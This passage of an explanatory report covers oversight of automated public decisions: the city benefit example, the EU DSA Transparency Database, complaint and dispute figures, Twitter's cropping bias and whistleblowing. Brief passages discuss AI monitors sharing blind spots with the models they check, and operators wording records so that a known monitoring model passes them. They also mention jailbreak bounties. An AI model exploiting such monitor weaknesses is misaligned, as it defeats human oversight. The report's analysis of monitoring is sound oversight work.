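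The problem is much smaller in the city. At a minute each, the journalist could read all 4,000 refusals in 67 hours, less than two working weeks. If she spent ten minutes on each, checking the sum and comparing the form with the register, she would need about four months. That is a lot of work for a newspaper, but manageable for a tenants' union with several volunteers. The main difficulty in the city is noticing what is wrong with a record when reading it.

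### Reading a record without seeing the fault

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested something similar in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a computer model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see how the model turned these facts into a price, while others saw only the facts and the result.

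People who could see inside the two-fact model were better at predicting the prices it would give, but seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. For example, the model greatly overpriced an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who could see how it had calculated the price corrected it less. The researchers suspected information overload. People who are busy following a calculation may not stop to consider how unusual the flat is.

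The participants saw numbers and weights instead of written reasons, and they had no personal interest in the flats. The claimant is in a better position, because she doesn't need to follow the system's calculation to know that her son has moved out. The result is more worrying for the journalist, who may check that 1,950 plus 950 is 2,900 and move on to the next record, satisfied, without wondering why the form listed one adult and the register two.

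In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. This suggests that the city should name the register entry and the documents behind each refusal, and should not let a model smooth out contradictions in the record.

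Reasoning traces are harder to understand than they look. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which earlier step in a model's trace had influenced a later one. The researchers knew the answers because they had measured the effect of changing the steps. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right 42% of the time.

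Readers tend to see a trace as a story in which each step leads to the next, as it would if a person had written it. If the trace of the claimant's case mentions a missing lease just before the refusal, almost anyone would conclude that the missing lease caused the refusal. Rerunning the claim with a lease might show whether that is true, but reading the trace more carefully won't.

### Why each reader leaves the work to others

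Even readers who could find a fault may not try. Everyone in the city benefits a little if someone finds the problem with the register, but only the person who reads the records gives up an evening. Each resident therefore has a reason to hope someone else will read them.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose n people would each gain b if at least one of them read the records, and reading costs each reader c. Someone who reads is sure of b − c. Someone who doesn't read gets b only if one of the others does. If everybody is equally likely to leave the work to the others, and each is indifferent between reading and not reading, the chance that all n − 1 others leave it must be c/b. The chance that nobody reads at all is then

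(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If finding the fault is worth five times the effort it takes, c/b is 0.2. Opening the records to more people then raises the chance that nobody reads them, from 4% with two possible readers to 17% with ten and almost 20% with a thousand.

People differ more in reality than in the model. A claimant has a strong reason to read her own refusal, and no neighbour can do it for her unless she shows him the letter. A journalist gains more from being the first to find a fault than from reading about it in another newspaper. Free riding is most likely with faults that do a little harm to many people and don't make a good story, such as a system taking a week too long to accept letters from one district.

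It also depends on people not knowing what the others are doing. If the tenants' union gives each of 40 volunteers 100 different refusals, each volunteer has less than two hours' work at a minute a record, and knows that nobody else is reading the same ones. The city can help by letting readers mark which records they have checked. It should show these marks only as a guide, since a reader who sees that five people have checked a record may assume it is fine.

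### Hiding a fault among too many records

An operator that wants to hide something can do so by publishing more. In *Managing Opacity*, Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) use the term "strategic opacity" for cases where an organisation that has to disclose information releases so much that readers spend their time on unimportant material and miss what matters.

The benefit office could hide faulty refusals without saying anything false. It could publish every line of the system's log, which would come to six million lines a year for 20,000 decisions at 300 lines each. It could let the language model phrase the same reason in 40 different ways, so that a search for one phrase finds only a few of the 300 faulty refusals. Or it could publish nothing for two months and then release everything on the Friday before a holiday.

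Some entries in the Transparency Database look like this, for instance when the platform X files hardly anything for weeks and then spreads the missing entries over the following months. But there is no evidence that any platform has done this to hide something. Poor software and different readings of the rules can have the same effect, and Trujillo and colleagues say the data can't show the cause.

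Since outsiders can't prove intention, the rules should deal with the effect. The city can require a fixed code for each reason and a regular publication date. The ombudsman can also test the archive by giving someone from outside the office an hour to find every refusal that relied on Instruction 12. If she can't, the office has to improve the archive, whatever its motives.

Publishing the six million log lines does harm when people have to search through them to find the 4,000 refusals. Putting the log lines in a separate file and making the refusals easy to find prevents this, so there is no need to publish less.

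### Ways to cope with the volume

There are several ways to reduce the amount of reading, and they find different faults.

| Remedy | Faults it helps to find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layered summaries | Large differences in the totals | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Standard fields | Mistakes that many records share | False entries, and facts that have no field |
| Random samples | Common mistakes | Rare mistakes |
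| Alerts for unusual cases | Sudden changes and strange records | Mistakes that happen every day |
| Paid intermediaries | Mistakes that take skill or patience to find | Whatever their employer doesn't pay them to look for |
| Language models as readers | Contradictions and odd wording in any record | Mistakes that the model would make itself |

A layered summary starts with a few totals and lets the reader click through to more detail. The Commission's software already does part of this by counting the entries that share a platform, day, category and type of decision. Maynard used these counts to reduce the whole database to about two megabytes, small enough for an ordinary website. He warns that a total across all platforms mostly measures Google Shopping. The counts also leave out the written reasons, so a reader can use them to decide where to look but not to find out what went wrong.

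Standard fields let readers find all 300 refusals in which the form and the register disagree. However, a field only helps if everyone understands it the same way. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but have marked no entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before entries are published. Tessa and colleagues found 12,010 entries in which TikTok claimed to have acted on content before anyone had published it. An automatic check could easily have caught those, but it would not catch a wrong date that was plausible.

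Alerts can greatly reduce the work, even when most of them are false. Suppose a fault affects one in 100,000 of the eight platforms' entries, or about 34 a day, and an alert catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would produce about 3,450 alerts a day, of which only 31 would be correct. Seven people could read all the alerts, while reading every entry would take 7,100.

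The eight peaks in the election study were a kind of alert, but someone still had to work out what had caused them. That was possible when LinkedIn had given a specific reason and hardly possible when TikTok had given a general one. The register problem in the city would probably not trigger an alert, because it produces about six ordinary-looking refusals every week.

Paid intermediaries solve the free-rider problem most directly, since reading is their job. Reading every refusal in the city, at ten minutes each, would take about 670 hours a year, or less than half of one full-time post. Larger systems would cost more to monitor. The EU gives some organisations the status of "trusted flagger", so that platforms deal with their reports of illegal content first, but Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that these organisations have limited resources. If the city creates a post for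 a reader, the council should fund it through the ombudsman, so that the benefit office can't cut the budget after an embarrassing discovery.

The city could sensibly combine fixed codes for the reasons, a paid reader, and a random sample of refusals. The reader would check the sample by phoning the households, because the records themselves look normal even when they are wrong. If he samples 200 of the 4,000 refusals, he can expect about 15 to contain the mistake about a child who has left home.

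### Language models as readers

A language model can read all the records. If an entry takes 300 tokens and the model costs one euro per million tokens, reading the eight platforms' 3.4 million daily entries would cost about 1,000 euros a day. Reading a year's decisions in the city would cost less than a restaurant meal, so the number of records would no longer be the main obstacle.

Outsiders have started to use AI to search published records. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, present a tool that connects an AI assistant to platforms' published risk assessments and audits and gives the page number of each passage it finds. They acknowledge that it searches for exact words, so it can miss a passage that uses a different term, and that it sometimes misreads tables and footnotes. The page numbers are probably its most important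 feature, because they let readers check each passage themselves.

Researchers have also tried to use language models to make up for vague entries in the database. Ranucci and colleagues describe two such projects. Aspromonte and colleagues had language models explain entries by finding the relevant sections of a platform's terms, and Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's entries to the most relevant clause. Eßer and Spanakis also labelled 100 entries by hand and found that both the entries and the clauses were often very broad. For example, if a platform says only that a video broke its safety rules, a model may find ten clauses that fit.

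In a test of a related task, Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read 447 policy documents from 31 online services and decide which of the database's categories each passage belonged to. One of the researchers then labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The researcher agreed with only 30% of the categories the model had assigned, and the model had found 43% of the categories the researcher had assigned.

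The model's 94% accuracy in the same test is misleading. It was high because most categories don't apply to most passages and the model usually answered "no". A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 96%. The disagreement may also be partly due to the overlapping categories or the single human reader. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and a newer one would probably do better, but no model can choose correctly between two categories when both apply.

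A more basic problem is that a model asked to supply the missing rule can find a clause that would justify removing the gardening video, but can't establish whether the platform relied on it. The model's answer is another rationale written after the decision, and it comes from outside the organisation that decided. Such links are useful as questions to put to the platform, but they shouldn't go into the database as the platform's reasons.

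#### Shared blind spots

An AI reader may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the city's model wrongly rejects 100 landlords' letters because it doesn't recognise an old-fashioned way of writing dates. If a reader model missed one mistake in ten, and its errors were unrelated to the first model's, it would find about 90 of the 100. If it came from the same developer and had been trained on much the same text, it might reject the same letters for the same reason and find almost none of the mistakes. Running it again wouldn't reveal them, and its report would falsely reassure the people who read it.

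Goel and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured the similarity of language models by how much their mistakes overlapped. Models that acted as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Models' mistakes were also becoming more similar as the models became more capable. The researchers tested general question-answering rather than benefit decisions, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be in the city.

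METR took a similar risk in the Hugging Face investigation. It read the transcripts with help from a model that had taken part in the attack.

The ombudsman should choose a model to read the records from a different developer than the one that supplies the benefit system, although the two models may still make the same mistakes. Where the law allows it, he should give the model the application and the register entry as well as the city's account of them. Otherwise it can check only whether the account is consistent. He should also consider that the records may be worded to manipulate the model, because an office that knows which model reads its records can learn what phrasing passes the check.

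Someone monitoring refusals can test an AI reader by planting mistakes. For example, they could add one mistake to each of 50 correct refusals and mix these with the real ones. If the AI finds 45 of them, it is probably worth using for mistakes of that type. If it finds all the wrong sums but none of the mistakes about sons who have moved out, a person still has to check the files where that second mistake could occur. The planted mistakes should come from real complaints, since a model asked to invent them may produce only the kinds it can already find.

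## Turning what readers notice into corrections

The journalist has a list of refusals in which the form and the register differ on who lives in the home. She sends a question to the households through the ombudsman. Twenty reply, and 17 can show that a son or daughter had already moved out. She now has good evidence of a fault, but nobody has received any benefit because of it.

### From a report to a corrected decision

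She first needs somewhere to report it. Every public record should carry the same address and telephone number, and anyone should be able to use them, including people who have never claimed benefit. The office should issue a receipt at once and send a copy of the report to the ombudsman, so that no report can be lost unnoticed.

Someone then has to sort the reports, starting with any that involve a household facing eviction. After that, the main question is whether a report concerns one fact, such as a mistyped wage, or a rule that the system also applied to other people. The number of similar reports may affect how soon the office looks into them, but it shouldn't affect what the office concludes, because neighbours can coordinate false complaints.

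A deadline of, say, four weeks is useful only if something happens when the office misses it. The report could pass automatically to the ombudsman, and the claimant's six weeks for objecting could pause until she has an answer.

The office should explain in its answer what it checked, what it found and which decisions it will change. It should quote the rule or document it relies on instead of just citing it. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) reported that when 24 people who were new to two AI bills tested an AI tool, citations rarely led them to check the source.

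If the report is right about Instruction 12, the office has to search for every refusal that relied on it, reopen those cases and pay what it owes, even to people who never complained. Changing the instruction from next month would help only future claimants. Finally, the office publishes, without names, the report, its answer and the number of decisions it changed.

| Step | Usual failure | Sign of the failure |
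|---|---|---|
| Place to report | People can't find it, or only claimants may use it | Councillors and newspapers hear about faults before the office does |
| Sorting | Staff treat a faulty rule as a series of unrelated mistakes | The same fault keeps arriving under new case numbers |
| Deadline | The office stops the clock by asking for more documents | Answers look prompt, but many cases are "awaiting information" |
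| Reasoned answer | A standard letter repeats the refusal | Different complaints receive the same paragraph |
| Similar past cases | Only people who complained get a correction | Corrections never outnumber successful complaints |
| Publication | The office publishes only a total of "resolved" reports | Nobody can trace a report to a changed decision |

The last failure is common among platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported 388,095 actions following users' notices of illegal content in the second half of 2025, but the Transparency Database contained none of them. A user who had sent X a notice couldn't have found the result there.

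### Someone who can order a change

The benefit office has reasons to resist correcting the 300 refusals. Correcting them costs about 1.1 million euros a year, at 3,600 euros a household, and the head of the office has to admit that his instruction was wrong.

Bad publicity may be enough to persuade an operator to correct its system. It was enough for xAI, which corrected Grok 4 within days. But publicity works only when the problem makes a good story and the operator minds looking bad.

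Informal monitoring therefore needs somebody who can demand the files, set aside a decision, order a search for similar cases and suspend a rule. A court can usually set aside the decision to refuse a claim, but the claimant has to bring the case. Ombudsmen in many countries can only make recommendations. The council could give its ombudsman more power, or require the office to follow his recommendations unless the council votes in public to reject one. He wouldn't have to use this power often, since an office that expects to be overruled has a reason to correct its mistakes first.

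### Complaints against platforms

The Digital Services Act is a large test of complaint channels that can do little to compel platforms. Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform that removed their post or suspended their account. People can also complain if a platform rejected their notice of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

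By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions in this way, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is far more corrections than anyone has traced to the public database. The complainants knew what they had posted and had a reason to want it restored.

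The reversal rate alone doesn't show how good a platform's decisions are. Maynard lists rates from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. SHEIN may remove products carelessly and restore them readily. YouTube may make few mistakes, or it may be unwilling to correct them.

Independent review could help tell these apart. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin is one of the largest sources of figures. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* give these figures for October 2025 to September 2026.

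| Stage or result | Number |
|---|---|
| Disputes received | 43,000 |
| Disputes first judged eligible | More than 19,600 |
| Decisions issued | More than 16,800 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 10,000 |
| Decided for the platform because Article 21 didn't apply | 1,950 |
| Decided after reviewing the content | Nearly 5,000 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in about 3,700 cases, or 74% of those where it could review the content. For YouTube the share was 93%, which makes the 9.6% internal reversal rate look suspiciously low.

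The two figures describe different cases, though. People who go to an outside body probably have stronger complaints than average. The centre can also review a post without the platform's help if the post is still online, so its figures may overrepresent harmful posts that platforms left up. It examined about 1,000 cases of suspected fraud that platforms had not removed and found that 86% broke the platforms' own rules. The 74% is therefore good evidence that outside review finds mistakes that platforms missed, but it isn't the error rate for all their decisions. El Español's *La DSA obliga a las 'big tech' a revertir casi 50 millones* (2026) reports that outside bodies had reversed 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. A change in the kinds of dispute could explain much of the rise.

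The 10,000 decisions made without the content are more troubling. Most concerned suspended accounts. The user won, but nobody outside the platform learned whether the suspension was justified. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the decisions are not binding, so a platform that sends nothing can lose every case and still leave the accounts closed. The centre complains that outsiders can hardly see how often platforms carry out its decisions.

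The campaign group HateAid (2025) tested the reporting, complaint and dispute channels between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026), which the European Commission procured from outside experts, gives a milder assessment. It describes the system as working and developing, but the problems it examines include the exchange of information, how platforms tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, and whether platforms implement those bodies' decisions.

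People also disagree about who should pay. Eleven bodies now hear cases free of charge, and the platform bears the cost even when it wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec gave complainants access to binding outside review. Complainants paid a fee, but if they won, they got it back and the provider paid for the review. Providers' decisions became more accurate. The final law, however, made decisions non-binding, and competition for users drove the fees to zero.

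Sullivan and his co-authors work with a group of platforms, which would save money if fewer people complained. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, has the opposite interest. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), he argues that even non-binding decisions reveal recurring faults and push platforms to reconsider. The experiment changed both the fee and the provider's obligations, so it is weak evidence for charging a household that has just lost its housing benefit. The city can avoid the problem by giving the ombudsman a fixed budget, so that claimants pay no fee and he doesn't earn more by taking extra cases.

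### Reporting a flaw in the model

A complaint about one refusal can't fix the language model behind it. If the model is biased against clumsy grammar, the same flaw may affect every city that rents the model, and only the developer can retrain it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) compares this situation with software security, where outsiders have established ways to report a weakness. People who find flaws in AI models often don't know whom to tell, and some fear that the developer will close their account or sue them for testing the model. Sometimes they tell only one developer about a flaw that other models share. The paper proposes a standard report form with rules for responsible testing, and programmes in which developers accept reports of many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish good-faith research. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone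 whose systems might have the flaw.

The rewards developers offered in the following months covered much less. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered selected testers up to 25,000 dollars for a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards on dangerous questions, mainly about biological and chemical weapons. This work is useful, but a tenants' lawyer whose 50 reruns showed that grammar affects benefit decisions couldn't have used either programme. The city's contract should therefore require the supplier to answer such reports and to warn its other customers.

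### How Twitter users found a biased crop

In September 2020, the doctoral student Colin Madland posted pictures of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. Twitter's software automatically cropped the preview to show only Madland, who is white. Other users then experimented with tall images that had a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. The programmer Tony Arcieri used photos of the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, and the preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom.

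Twitter replied that its pre-launch tests had found no racial or gender bias. The users had no rationale to read, but they could post an image of their choice and see the result within seconds, so they were in effect rerunning the system with one fact changed.

Their most popular examples were not a fair sample, because nobody has a reason to share results that show both races equally often. The researcher Vinay Prabhu tried 92 pairs, and the crop kept the Black face in 52 of them. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so his test could neither confirm nor rule out a small bias.

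Twitter's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They joined photographs of celebrities from different groups and recorded which person the model chose. Compared with an equal chance of being chosen, the company reported a difference of 4% in favour of white people over Black people, 7% in favour of white women over Black women, and 8% in favour of women over men. The test confirmed that the model was biased, but much less than the viral examples suggested.

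In May 2021, after a trial that began in March, Twitter started showing ordinary photographs uncropped in its phone apps. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. It published its code, and that summer it offered prizes for finding further harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that the cropping model gave higher scores to those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

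Access to the reasons would probably not have exposed the bias any sooner. The reason for each crop would have been a prediction that people would look at that part of the picture first, which sounds harmless and doesn't mention race. The scores behind the choice would have helped more. The crop centred on the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score between two faces decided which person appeared. The researchers identified this as one cause of the unequal results, and outsiders with the scores could have noticed it in 2020. If Twitter had published its original tests, outsiders could also have asked why those tests missed the problem.

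A benefit claimant can't submit 92 altered applications and compare the answers, so she depends much more on published records and on someone with the power to order reruns.

### Employees who speak up

Some faults are visible only to staff. A caseworker may know for months that the register is out of date, or see a colleague persuade applicants to withdraw. She risks her job if she reports either problem to the head of the office, so she needs to be able to go directly to the ombudsman.

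AI companies' staff have a similar problem. The table in *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six say they have a whistleblowing policy, but the table lists only OpenAI's as public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own. The table is undated and doesn't reflect this, so OpenAI's is the only policy that both sources confirm is public. None of the six publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them.

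A published whistleblowing policy can still be weak. Transformer criticises OpenAI's for giving little detail about protection and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies and found that many didn't know or understand their employers' procedures. One employee wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and its interviewees may not be typical, but the companies could easily show whether AIWI is wrong by publishing outcome figures.

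The law gives whistleblowers some help. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, extended protection for staff at frontier AI companies, although it covers fewer kinds of worker than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The EU protects people who report breaches of its law, and in late 2025 it opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them tried an official channel before going to the press. The operator has therefore usually had a chance to correct the fault before a newspaper gets the story.

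### Whose complaints go unheard

Complaining takes time, some skill with official language, and confidence that it won't make things worse. Suppose the city wrongly refuses 200 people who read its letters easily and 200 who struggle with them. If 30% of the first group complain and 5% of the second, the office receives 60 complaints from the first group and 10 from the second. It will naturally correct the first group's problems first, and the second group will seem to have few problems when the office looks at its figures.

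Many people don't know they can complain. Hughes admits that when the first dispute bodies opened in 2024, most people in the EU didn't know they existed. His centre has since received 65,000 disputes, about one for every 1,800 internal appeals that platforms had rejected by February 2026. Other bodies also received disputes, and the periods differ, but very few people take a rejected appeal to an outside body.

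Claimants need help from other people as well as training in how to argue. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about an invented case in which a city uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. She found that people's ability to contest a decision depends on the officials and third parties they deal with as well as on themselves. For example, a claimant may need a caseworker to explain the letter and a neighbour to come to the appointment.

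The city can accept complaints by telephone, in person and in any language, and let social workers and tenants' groups complain on someone's behalf. It should also promise that a complaint will never trigger a fraud investigation of the complainant, because fear of an investigation will silence honest people too. These measures won't reach everyone, so the ombudsman should compare the complainants with the wrongly refused households in his random sample. If people who need an interpreter make up a third of those households but only a tenth of the complainants, he knows to check that group's refusals without waiting for a complaint.

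### Measuring what readers miss

Complaints may fall because the system has improved or because people have given up complaining. To find out which, the ombudsman can insert known errors into a test copy of the records. The errors shouldn't go into the real archive, where somebody might act on them.

Suppose he copies 1,000 refusals, plants 50 errors and gives the copy to the people who usually read the archive. After six weeks they have reported 20 of the errors, or 40%, and half of those 20 were reported within ten days. The median delay for all 50 is more than six weeks, because 30 are still unfound. Giving ten days as the typical delay would be misleading, since it counts only the errors that were found. If the 20 consist of 18 of the 25 wrong sums but only two of the 25 mistakes about who lives in a home, the readers are good at checking arithmetic but poor at finding the mistakes that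 matter most here.

The real figure may be lower, since readers pay more attention when they know about a test. The test also can't measure how well claimants notice mistakes about themselves, because the planted errors don't describe a real person who would know they were false. To measure that, the ombudsman has to investigate a sample of real refusals and count how many of the wrong ones the claimants had already reported.

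He can also estimate how many real errors remain by asking two groups to search the same records separately. Suppose a tenants' union finds 30 wrong refusals, a group of law students finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The union found 12 of the students' 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the errors, its 30 discoveries imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the groups found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 of the estimated total of 100 remain unfound. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Because an overlap of 12 is small, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 65 to 130.

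The calculation assumes that errors found by one group are no more likely than others to be found by the other group. In practice, both groups will notice the obvious errors. If there are 100 errors but the groups have 24 finds in common instead of 12, the estimate falls to 30 × 40 ÷ 24 = 50. Together they have found 46 different errors, so only four seem to be left, when there are 54. Errors that nobody could recognise from the records don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

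The estimate can also be too high. If the groups divide the records between them to save time, they will find few of the same errors, and the small overlap will greatly inflate the estimate. The ombudsman should give both groups the same files, keep them from comparing notes until they finish, and verify every error before counting it.

### When to add audits or withdraw the system

The council should decide which results it will accept before it sees any, or the office will find a reason to accept whatever results it gets. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but they could look like this.

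| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Readers find fewer than half of the planted errors within six weeks | Add regular audits of randomly chosen files |
| A random investigation finds a type of error that no reader has reported | Audit all the decisions where it could occur |
| A group has many wrong refusals but makes few complaints | Audit that group's refusals directly |
| A fault returns after the office has reported it as corrected | Suspend the rule and let an outside body supervise the repair |
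| Reruns keep showing that facts missing from the records change decisions | Withdraw the system from those decisions |
| The system wrongly refuses more people than officials do on the same claims, and the supplier can't repair it by a fixed date | Withdraw the system |

The first three results show that informal monitoring isn't enough, although the system may still be worth keeping. More readers or auditors can't make up for the last two, because the city would keep making wrong decisions and only document them more thoroughly. If the city withdraws the system, officials should decide new claims and review the earlier refusals the fault could have affected, starting with households about to lose their homes.
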